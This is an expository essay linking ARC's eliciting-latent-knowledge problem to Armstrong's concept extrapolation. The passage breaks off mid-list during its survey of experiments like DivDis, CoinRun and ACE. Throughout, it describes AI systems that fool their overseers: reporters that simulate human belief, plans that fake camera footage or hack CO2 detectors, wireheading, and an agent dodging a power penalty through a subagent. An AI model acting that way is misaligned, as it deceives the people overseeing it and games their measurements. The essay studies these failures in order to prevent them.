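# Eliciting latent knowledge as a problem of concept extrapolation

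## The two problems before 2022: ARC's vault and Armstrong's model splintering

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to answer honestly about things it knows but its human overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, posed it under that name in December 2021. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept, such as "mass" or "a happy person", from the setting where it was learned or defined to one where its meaning is no longer obvious. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had been writing since 2020 about this task and the failure that makes it necessary. Both problems belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Armstrong holds that almost every alignment problem contains concept extrapolation. If so,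 ELK should be an instance of it, but whether it is depends on exactly how the two problems are defined.

### A diamond, some cameras and a reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and the useful ways of combining the actuators are too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate samples of the predicted footage, which they can do without understanding the actions, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage should rate well.

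But some action sequences tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the film looks perfect. The search scores those sequences as highly as the ones that protect the diamond. ARC favours adding cameras, which helps, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past any fixed set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding more is in an arms race with their own security system.

ARC's alternative starts from the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the cameras will go on showing a diamond after a thief has rigged them, its internal computation must reflect the rigging, since otherwise the forecast would be luck. This information is the latent knowledge, and ARC tries to extract it by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" For training data, people let a weak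 AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious, and label the scenes they feel sure about. ARC hopes the reporter will still answer correctly in scenes that no human could judge.

Two different reporters fit such data. ARC describes them with Bayes nets, graphs in which each node is a variable (the voltage on a wire, the diamond's location) and the arrows show which variables depend on which. Suppose the predictor uses one Bayes net and the human uses another. One reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's nodes onto the human's. The predictor might have a node for whatever occupies each point (x, y, z) in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond and sets the human node to match. The other reporter, the human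 simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happened | What the cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, cameras honest | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
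| Diamond visibly stolen | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, footage faked | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters agree on scenes that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss there, which measures a model's errors on its training data. Nothing in those data steers gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce this loss, towards one or the other. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. If the owner ends up with the human simulator, the search again favours any plan that fools a human.

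### ARC's conditions, and one round of the game

ARC holds proposals to a worst-case standard. A training strategy fails if anyone can describe a plausible predictor for which it produces a dishonest reporter, however unlikely that predictor may be. ARC uses this standard because it fears that methods that work on roughly human-level systems will fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving too little time to invent others. The standard also lets researchers try out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one on a real network. However, failure under this standard is weak evidence about how a strategy would do on the systems people actually build. In practice, ARC advises training many reporters, using several of the strategies it had just rejected, and distrusting any plan if even one reporter flags tampering.

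ARC is much more lenient about the questions themselves. A valid counterexample needs a model that understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Usually, the evidence that it knows is that the model correctly predicts the effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place. ARC calls this restriction to clear-cut cases "narrow" elicitation. If a thief has swapped your chair for an identical one, the reporter must not answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced the chair a sliver at a time, ARC does not much mind whether the reporter calls the result "the same chair", as long as it does not imply that nothing happened. ARC is betting that it can leave borderline cases for later, because if it is unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and well, something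 has already gone wrong.

The last condition is that an honest system should need only a little more computation than an unaligned system built for the same job, and should do that job about as well. Otherwise somebody will have a reason to build the unaligned one.

Christiano and colleagues then proceed in rounds, in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. In one round, the builder changes who labels the data. A trusted human operates the vault and tries to fool a second human who is watching. The operator supplies the labels because they know what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong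 and is penalized in training, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

The breaker replies with a better imitator. This reporter still uses only human concepts, but it reasons with them as thoroughly as it can, so it checks all hundred weaknesses. It catches number 9 and matches every label the operator can produce. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The imitator has no concept for the attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

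The builder next suggests using AI assistants to speed up science until people know whatever the predictor knows. The breaker can answer that science may be the less efficient way to learn. A network that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. The builder then proposes that people skip the science and adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best.

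Ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts in the AI's world-model and those in the human's. The best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well and still not know how to label a scene. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for finding which parts of such a net correspond to the things people care about.

Mismatch between the predictor's net and the human's can also make a penalty on complicated reporters select the wrong one. When the nets are similar, the penalty favours the direct translator, which only has to look things up, over the human simulator, which has to contain an entire model of human reasoning. But the simulator's size depends only on the human's net, while the translator grows with the distance between the two nets. If the predictor's net describes rigid bodies, the translation is short. It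 gets longer with each layer added beneath them, from molecules to atoms to fields. At some point imitating a human becomes the simpler program, and the penalty selects the human simulator.

ARC uses the physics as a convenient illustration and doubts that real mismatches will be so clean. Its main worry is networks whose workings do not match human concepts at any level. ARC did not know how much of ELK this accounts for, and thought it might be half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

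### Models that splinter

Armstrong approached changing concepts through values. People state what they want in terms of some picture of the world, and then the picture changes. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of the conviction that honour is vital. In societies that held it, honour covered reputation, chastity, keeping one's word and readiness for revenge, and people probably saw it as one thing. Those qualities have since become separate, so an instruction to "increase honour" no longer has a definite meaning.

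According to Armstrong, most theoretical work imagines an ideal model that covers every possible world and treats real models as approximations to it. He proposed instead studying the step from one imperfect model to the next. Nobody has a complete theory of morality for a machine to approximate, but people do extend their moral rules to new cases, often tolerably well. An ideal reasoner can also miss the point at which its old goals need attention. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all the computer programs that might be generating its observations, would go from classical to quantum physics by shifting weight between programs. It does the same after any other observation, so nothing in its procedure would single out this change.

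Armstrong's August 2020 technical note, *Technical model refinement formalism*, represents a world-model as a triple, M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features, the quantities or properties the model uses to describe things. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values the model covers. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, so information about some features gives probabilities for others. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂.

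In the ideal gas model, for example, F contains pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q puts its weight on combinations that satisfy PV = nRT, where R is a constant. Given V, T and n, the model predicts P. A more detailed model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) describes atoms bouncing around in a box, and its features are the position, velocity and type of every atom. The two models share no features, so comparing them requires a map q from each arrangement of atoms to values of P, V, T and n. V is the size of the box, n comes from counting atoms, T is proportional to the atoms' average kinetic energy, and P is the average force of their impacts per unit area of wall.

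Many arrangements share a single coarse description. Write q⁻¹(E₁) for all the arrangements that q sends into E₁. The atomic model then makes its own predictions about the old features:

Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*( q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂) ).

The pressures M\* predicts are those produced by all the arrangements of atoms with the given volume, temperature and amount. If these predictions are at least as good as M's, on some mix of accuracy and simplicity, M\* is a refinement of M.

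Armstrong discussed this comparison in a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. With one type of atom, the ideal gas law emerges as a statistical summary of the bouncing (strictly, this needs atoms that take up no room and do not attract one another). With several types, the two sets of predictions can diverge, and something like the van der Waals equation, which has different constants for each gas, has to replace the ideal law. For one mole of gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin, the ideal law gives about 24.9 bar whatever the gas is, while van der Waals gives roughly 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 for helium. The single environment "one mole in one litre at 300 kelvin" has therefore become several.

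Pressure and temperature remained well defined after that change, but a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for an AI, may not. Armstrong calls R\* a refactoring of an old reward R if the two agree wherever the old model applied, meaning that R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every new environment e\* that has an old counterpart. A reward usually has many refactorings. In an example he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs, and its reward is the number of red objects. Counting smooth objects or cubes would have given the same score on everything the machine has met, but the three counts differ once a furry red cube arrives. The reward has then splintered, which in the formalism means that it has no unique natural refactoring.

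The definition depends on the word "natural". Without it, "count the red objects except this one" would also qualify, and every reward would splinter all the time. Armstrong left naturalness to an informal judgement of simplicity and admitted that the definition was full of such caveats. A later post, *Generalised models as a category*, loosened the map q into a relation that can link an environment in either model to several in the other, so neither model has to be the finer one. That made the scheme more general, perhaps too general. Armstrong told AXRP that it is relatively easy to construct toy worlds where extending a concept works and others where it cannot. The formalism can describe a splintering precisely but does not by itself provide a way to repair it.

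In March 2022, Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman published definitions that settled the vocabulary. Model splintering is what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one world-model break down in the move to another. Concept extrapolation is extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another, and so is the remedy for splintering. When the concept is a value, preference, goal or reward function, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation. A concept can have more than one legitimate extrapolation. Armstrong pointed out in the interview that temperature has at least two. One is the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and another is the sensation of hot and cold that psychologists and neuroscientists study.

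ARC presented ELK as partly an older problem. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" in roughly its older sense, and say that anyone who finds ELK important owes considerable credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were interested in it much earlier. In a short entry on model splintering in their survey of related work, they describe Armstrong's problem as translating reward functions from one model to another, and object that he takes a partial translation between the models as given. In the gas example, that partial translation would presumably be the map q, which someone who knows physics can write down. For narrow ELK, a partial translation of that kind would be enough, and the whole difficulty is obtaining it. ARC therefore called model splintering "in some sense" the "other half" of ontology identification, the half it was setting aside.

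## 2022: Armstrong's argument and the objections to it

Armstrong appears never to have written about ELK. It does not come up in his AXRP interview, and the posts in which he explained concept extrapolation in 2022 use other examples. Anyone who reads ELK as concept extrapolation has to argue from those examples and his general claim about alignment. The examples, the two-stage method and the cautious way of mixing rewards are Armstrong's, but applying them to ARC's vault is an inference.

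Armstrong finds concept extrapolation in almost every alignment problem because people state their goals in loose terms. They want AI to produce a safe and flourishing world, but nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" well enough to cover every future a powerful AI might bring about. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that value extrapolation would make most other safety methods easier, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

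One of his examples is attainable utility preservation, a method for stopping an AI from gaining too much power. It subtracts a penalty from the AI's reward:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Q_R′(s, a) − Q_R′(s, ∅) |, summed over many other goals R′.

Here Q_R′(s, a) is how well the AI could go on to achieve the goal R′ after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. An action that greatly changes what the AI could achieve gets a large penalty. In ordinary situations the penalty tracks the AI's power fairly well, but Armstrong constructed a case in which the AI evades it by using a subagent. The penalty then no longer tracks power, and Armstrong would like an AI that extends the concept of power to such cases.

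### From happy videos to the vault

Armstrong's usual example is an AI trained on videos of happy humans. The reward people intended, R1, is "make humans happy", but they might instead get R2, "make videos of happy humans". Every training video fits both, though Armstrong told AXRP that R2 fits slightly better because the training process actually rewarded videos. This hardly matters while the AI is weak, since the easiest way to get such a video is to film a happy human. Once the AI can generate convincing footage, it no longer needs the human. Armstrong treats a gain in capability like this as a change of world-model, in which two features that always went together become separate. An AI that follows R2 after this change might fill the universe with videos.

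The AI also has to be able to come up with R1. Armstrong thought it would, because a good model of the world will include the people in the videos and whatever makes them smile. Tying the reward to those people is less direct than tying it to the videos, but much easier than tying it to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

Another example, which he published with Gorman, is closer to ELK. People reward an AI for lowering the concentration of CO₂ in the atmosphere, which they measure with detectors spread over the Earth's surface. Low readings normally mean that there is little CO₂, but if the AI hacks the detectors, the readings fall while the concentration stays the same.

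| | Happy-human videos | CO₂ detectors | SmartVault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | Happy humans | Less CO₂ in the air | The diamond in the vault |
| What they can check | Videos | Readings | Camera footage |
| Intended candidate | R1: make humans happy | Lower the CO₂ | Direct translator |
| Unintended candidate | R2: make videos | Lower the readings | Human simulator |
| What separates the two | Generating videos | Hacking the detectors | Faking the footage |

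Only the SmartVault column is inferred. It treats a reporter as an extrapolation of the concept "the diamond is in the vault" from scenes people can judge to scenes they cannot. Christiano and colleagues nearly make the comparison themselves, since their report opens with an AI that tampers with cameras to show happy humans regardless of what is really happening.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* gives a reason to resist the comparison. On its account, the human simulator fails because it reasons on its own instead of using what the predictor has worked out, so it cannot handle questions harder than the ones it trained on. The problem is not a wrong objective, such as looking good to a human, because a reporter with exactly the right objective would fail in the same way if it did its own reasoning. R1 and R2, by contrast, differ only in their objectives. Defining the candidates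 as functions of the predictor's internal state mostly repairs the parallel. One function then reads whatever information the predictor has about the diamond and the other reads only the predicted footage, so choosing the right extrapolation also chooses the right structure.

Even so, ARC refuses to assume that the intended candidate will be near the top of the list, as Armstrong believes it will be for R1. If the ontology mismatch is bad enough, a great many wrong reporters would rank above the direct translator, and the method would fail before anyone had to choose between candidates.

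### Candidates first

Armstrong divides concept extrapolation into two stages. The AI first generates possible extrapolations, and then someone chooses among them or the AI combines them. One of his examples is a classifier that was meant to find collapsed lungs in X-rays but instead detected chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The system would produce one detector for collapsed lungs and another for chest drains, then present both to its programmers, who would choose the one they meant.

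Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human to choose between extrapolations is a stopgap for systems much less capable than humans and will ultimately stop working, though many people took it to be the main idea. He put generating the candidates first because he thought it harder to get the right extrapolation onto the list than to pick it out afterwards. Most machine-learning methods produce one candidate and ensembles produce a few. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but somebody must first supply a prior, an initial weighting of the hypotheses. Armstrong considers most of the problem solved if an AI has both happy humans and videos of happy humans as candidates, because somebody can then tell it which is right, or it can hedge.

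Armstrong proposes hedging with a conservative combination, which gives each candidate diminishing returns. One version is R = log(R1) + log(R2). Suppose that R1 counts happy humans, R2 counts videos, and an AI has a budget of 100. Making a human happy costs 10, and a video costs 1.

| The AI maximises | Videos | Happy humans |
|---|---|---|
| R1 + R2 | 100 | 0 |
| log(R1) + log(R2) | 50 | 5 |

Under the plain sum, a unit of budget earns one point if spent on videos and a tenth of a point if spent on people, so the best plan spends everything on videos. With logarithms, going from one happy human to two is worth as much as going from 50 videos to 100, and having no happy humans scores minus infinity. The best plan then spends half the budget on each, regardless of the units used for the rewards. If R1 awarded 20 points per happy human, the best plan under the plain sum would change to 10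 happy humans and no videos, but with logarithms it would still be 50 videos and 5 happy humans.

The number of candidates does matter. If there are a hundred with different goals, each gets a hundredth of the budget, enough for a tenth of a happy human. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts similarly objected that in a rich world-model, "happy humans" would be one hypothesis among exponentially many. Another commenter answered that "happy humans" would have exponentially many variants too. If half of the hundred candidates are variants of it, half the budget still goes to happy humans. Armstrong expected the simplest candidates to fall into two rough groups, one about the video feed and one about the humans in it.

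He called the combination "more a placeholder than a full method". It works badly when the candidate rewards are directly opposed. An AI can produce both some paperclips and some human flourishing, but it cannot compromise between a reward for extreme suffering and a reward for happiness.

A reporter answers only "safe" or "stolen", so there is no budget to divide. If "safe" scores 1 and "stolen" scores 0, the sum of the logarithms of the candidate reporters' scores is 0 when they all answer "safe" and minus infinity when any of them answers "stolen". The vault therefore carries out a plan only if the candidates unanimously answer "safe". If a thief has faked the footage, the direct translator's "stolen" is enough to stop the plan, so the owner does not need to know which candidate is honest.

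However, another reporter might memorise the training labels and answer "stolen" in every new case. It would fit the training data as well as the direct translator does, but it would veto every new plan, including the good ones. The owner therefore has to limit which reporters can veto plans, which requires some idea of which extrapolations are reasonable.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the practical advice to distrust any plan that one of many reporters flags, which is close to requiring unanimity. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced ELK, ARC said this works only if nobody has optimised the models to raise alarms or to be different for the sake of being different. Armstrong's first stage seems to need some pressure on the models to differ, since otherwise training may produce the same candidate many times.

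The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how such pressure can go wrong. Only the direct translator's answers vary among scenes with the same reassuring footage, which suggests rewarding reporters for variety. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out what a human would believe after seeing the footage, then uses the predictor's internal state to pick one of the possibilities at random. If a human would give theft a 5% chance, the reporter reports theft in about 5% of such scenes, regardless of which ones contain a thief, so its answers vary but are useless to the owner.

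### Facts, values and guarantees

The reporter is useful to the vault's owner only if it gives the diamond's actual location, a fact that the predictor already has. Extending a concept like "liberty" is a different task because there may be no single right answer. People who extend it to a new situation are partly deciding what it will mean. Armstrong does not think that human values have a true essence to discover. He counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, even though the result arguably contradicts what the writers intended.

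ARC relies on this difference. Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report, said in the Alignment Research Center discussion that ARC wants correct answers about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets". He thought such answers require no further deliberation about what a diamond is, and that they would help people keep their surroundings understandable while they deliberate about harder questions. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, doubted that the factual questions would stay so simple. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how humans model the world, and an AI that searches hard enough may find plans that exploit the details of that model. Steiner is probably right about the borderline cases. But ARC can exclude those and still have plenty of work left, because an answer may be completely unambiguous even when no human could discover it.

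Armstrong and ARC also disagree about what would count as success. ARC insists on a worst-case guarantee. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolation must work or must fail, and that its difficulty was "far more an experimental question" than a theoretical one. He wanted a solid theory before anyone relied on the method for a powerful AI, but he expected experiments to help him find it.

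Armstrong hoped for a theoretical formula that could identify wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal that measures its reward. He thought such a formula might not need much reference to human values, because a wireheading AI seizes a small part of the world when the reward is really about a much larger part. He gave 40% odds that such a formula exists. If one does, it would bear directly on ELK, because the vault could reject plans that work by controlling the cameras, regardless of what the reporters answered.

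### When the candidates disagree

A commenter who liked Armstrong's approach could imagine an AI that generates several hypotheses and notices when they conflict, but did not know what it should do next. An image classifier can print pictures for a person to judge. A more general AI might find that two inscrutably complicated concepts diverge, and have nothing to print. In the vault example, you could print the footage, but it looks perfect whether or not the diamond is there. The commenter considered motivating the AI to find out what the human really wants, so that it would work out how to ask. But then the system's safety depends on that motivation, and asking no longer protects anyone if the motivation is faulty.

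Gorman and Armstrong (2022) received a related question after a conference talk on using value extrapolation against wireheading. A commenter asked where the AI's decision to consult humans comes from if an external reward still trains it in the same way as before.

Armstrong had a partial answer. He expected later systems to combine candidates conservatively, or to use an idealised form of human feedback, which would itself be an extrapolation. He also sketched a design that generates the rewards, mixes them, and then looks for a policy that maximises the mix. The order of these steps makes the design cautious, so the AI does not have to decide to be cautious. He was unsure whether this was the best algorithm, since learning policies seems easier than learning rewards. The vault's owner could more simply reject any plan the reporters disagree about, which is enough as long as rejecting a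 plan loses little and false alarms are rare.

AXRP host Daniel Filan worried that there would be too many candidates. The Bitcoin blockchain keeps getting longer, so the world is always in a state it has never been in before. Suppose Filan wants his bank balance to be high. Everything he has done so far is also consistent with wanting it to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. You can invent a flip like this for any concept. A conservative combination can't handle it, because the two candidates are exact opposites after the flip.

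Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the space of possible extrapolations is huge, but he thought the space of useful ones was much smaller. If there is no evidence that Filan cares about blockchains, Armstrong would ignore the flip, just as people ignore the possibility that emeralds will turn blue next year. He also suggested that odd candidates tend to cancel out, since for every one that reverses the value of human life tomorrow, another doubles it.

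Filan asked why the average would not be zero. If human life has a value of 1 today, the average of "unchanged" (1) and "reversed" (−1) is 0, but adding "doubled" (2) raises it to two thirds. The average depends on which candidates it includes and how they are weighted, so the method needs a prior over concepts, as Filan pointed out. Armstrong suggested basing the prior partly on simplicity, though he did not want to rely on it too much. Human values also rarely reverse for no reason, and most people, if asked, would not want theirs to reverse when a blockchain grows.

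These replies seem good enough for a reporter that answers honestly until next Tuesday and falsely from then on. They do not help with the human simulator, which follows one rule throughout and may well be simpler than the direct translator.

### A reporter that keeps improving

If Armstrong is right, a solution to concept extrapolation would also solve ELK. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay from February 2022, argues conversely that a solution to ELK would extrapolate concepts much further than seems possible, and treats this as a reason to doubt that ELK can be solved.

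Let C be a set of cases in which a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" has an objective answer, and let E be the easy cases, which people can recognise and label perfectly. A reporter is conservative if it never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It is helpful if it answers yes in at least one case outside E. The essay supposes that someone has an automatic method that takes labels from E, along with a suitable predictor, and always finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. The owner can then do the following:

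1. Train a reporter on E. It answers yes in some new cases, and because it is conservative, those answers are right.
2. Add the new cases to E.
3. Train another predictor and reporter on the larger set, and keep the old reporter. The combined system answers yes if either reporter does, so it is still conservative.
4. Repeat. If a suitable predictor exists whenever E is smaller than C, the process can only come to rest when E = C.

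At that point the system answers every question correctly, including questions about situations nobody has imagined. The essay argues that this would require knowledge of human values, because people revise their concepts when they meet something unfamiliar, and how they revise them depends on their purposes. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event were separating licensed pilots from unlicensed ones when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the right licence. They could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their goals. The labels in E cover only plain facts, so it is hard to see how a reporter could have learned such goals from them. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short note with a similar argument, adds that ELK was supposed to avoid the problem of learning human values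 by learning only human concepts.

The reporter could stop before it reaches the strange cases, but the essay replies that deciding when to stop also requires knowledge of values. In the comments, one of the essay's defenders imagines a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its mirrored molecules are incompatible with all the food on Earth. A mirror-imaged diamond would be fine. A system with information only about geometry would have no basis for accepting the change to the diamond but refusing it for the dog.

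Several commenters objected that repeated rounds cannot create information that the first labels did not contain. The reply was that the rounds might just be a slow way of extracting the information already in those labels, and that nobody knows how much there is.

Another commenter showed that a reporter can improve forever and still gain little. Suppose that people have labelled essays of up to 100,000 characters by whether they are about astrology. In each round, the new classifier deletes one blank space from the end of an essay and passes the rest to the old classifier. Each round extends the classifier to some longer essays, but even infinitely many rounds only produce a classifier that ignores trailing spaces. The method's defenders conceded that it might have to guarantee solving some percentage of the remaining cases each round, which is a much stronger requirement than solving one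 new case.

Mistakes also build up. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding no wrong labels, a hundred rounds have only a 37% chance of adding none. The suggested remedy was to train several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and keep only the answers on which they agree, but reporters can make the same mistakes.

The most important objection for ELK is about the definition of C. The essay first defines C to exclude unclear cases, such as one in which somebody has ground the diamond to dust and left the dust in the vault. One commenter noticed that when the essay turns to values, C seems to include cases in which people would have to rethink what they mean by "diamond" or "vault". Under the original definition, the perfected reporter could give every plain fact about the diamond without ever having to decide what counts as liberty, so it would solve the narrow version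 of ELK but leave much of model splintering unsolved. Another commenter suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the remaining cases, and that the vault could carry out only plans for which the answer is a clear yes.

The reporter would still have to recognise ambiguous cases, which is the difficulty with the mirrored dog. The essay offers no formal proof that this is impossible, and concedes that either half of its argument could be wrong. A reporter would need to know very little about what people value to tell which changes matter for a diamond, but a good deal more to tell whether a patient is healthy.

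## 2022–2025: experiments on learning several candidate concepts

Armstrong's first stage is to generate the candidate concepts, but when two concepts fit the training data equally well, an ordinary network usually learns only the easier one.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a way round this. Suppose every labelled photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the ground, and both would be perfect until they met a cow in the desert. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads, which are separate classifiers on top of shared layers. Every head has to get the labelled photos right, but the heads also have to give different answers on a set of unlabelled photos, which includes some cows on sand. Training minimises

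Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

L_xent is the error of head fᵢ on the labelled photos. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photos, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. L_reg penalises a head for giving every unlabelled photo the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because a head that always contradicts another still uses the same feature. The first head's prediction determines the second's, so their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed. Mutual information is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. Two independent heads that each predict "cow" half the time would disagree on half the unlabelled photos.

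To choose a head, DivDis finds the unlabelled photos on which the heads disagree most, has a person label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of waterbirds and landbirds, in which every labelled waterbird had water behind it and every labelled landbird had land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, scored 82.4%, while an ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, worse than guessing.

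The vault's owner could not supply those labels, because the reporters disagree only on scenes with faked footage. Lee and colleagues also suggest checking which part of an image each head relies on. This needs no new labels, but the owner would have to recognise which part of the predictor's internal state represents the diamond.

### Smiling faces and double digits

In July 2022, Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman worked, released a similar test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. The test set contains equal numbers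 of each combination.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and text conflict. The benchmark records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that gets the matching images right and guesses on the conflicting ones already scores 0.75.

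One commenter saw the task as clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled ones to identify the smiling "HAPPY" group and the unsmiling "SAD" group, and then label the other two groups in the two possible ways. Each labelling gives one of the required classifiers. The commenter did not expect this simple version to win, but it shows how much information the unlabelled set provides.

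Someone else asked what would stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only the text and the other only the face. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it relies on a person already knowing the features. The first commenter replied that a customer buying a safety system would want its designers to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and said it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that helps engineers notice splintering in a system they already monitor.

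On AXRP, Armstrong gave an example in which the features are less obvious than they seem. Each labelled image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would also distinguish the classes, as would hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled images include many with a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead include digits whose left half comes from a zero and right half from a one, the useful candidates are the left and right halves.

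The labels are the same in both cases, so the unlabelled data determine which features count as separate. Armstrong said this insight came from running the experiments. It also partly answers Filan's worry about the blockchain, since such an algorithm need not cover every possible way a concept could split, only those that appear in its data.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong candidate and pursue it competently. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the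 end of the level.

The simplest remedy is to vary the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of them made a great difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. But this remedy requires a correct reward in the varied levels, and the vault's owner has no such reward for scenes with faked footage.

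In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that reward. They trained an agent in the usual levels, then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without any reward. A proprietary algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compared these recordings with the original data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical picture for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent trained on that reward for another 100,000 steps. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates without a human choice.

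| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

Each agent played 50,000 new levels. The standard agent beat the crude agent by only 3.63 percentage points, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters, while ACE beat the crude agent by 16.20. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. That result is hard to judge because Armstrong and colleagues gave no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels.

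The prudent agent is the closest thing to a test of the conservative combination, but the test is easy. Each candidate gives a reward only once per level, so an agent that has reached the wall gains nothing by staying there and may as well fetch the coin. In the example of the happy humans, by contrast, the AI can always get more reward by making another video. The human choice was also easy, because the coin is visible in the picture.

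### Disagreeing only in some places

DivDis trains its heads towards independence, regardless of the data. *Agree to Disagree* (also 2022) introduced a rival method, D-BAT, which trains its models to disagree on every unlabelled example. If the text and the face conflict in only 10% of images, neither independence nor total disagreement is the right target.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, described a version of ACE that asks for disagreement only on the examples where it seems most likely. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose that there are 1,000 unlabelled images, two heads and a bound of 10%, divided equally between the two ways of disagreeing. The algorithm then does the following:

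1. For each image, it multiplies the first head's probability of "no" by the second head's probability of "yes". If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the image scores 0.42.
2. It takes the 50 images with the highest scores and trains the first head towards "no" and the second towards "yes" on them.
3. It does the same for the opposite disagreement, with another 50 images.
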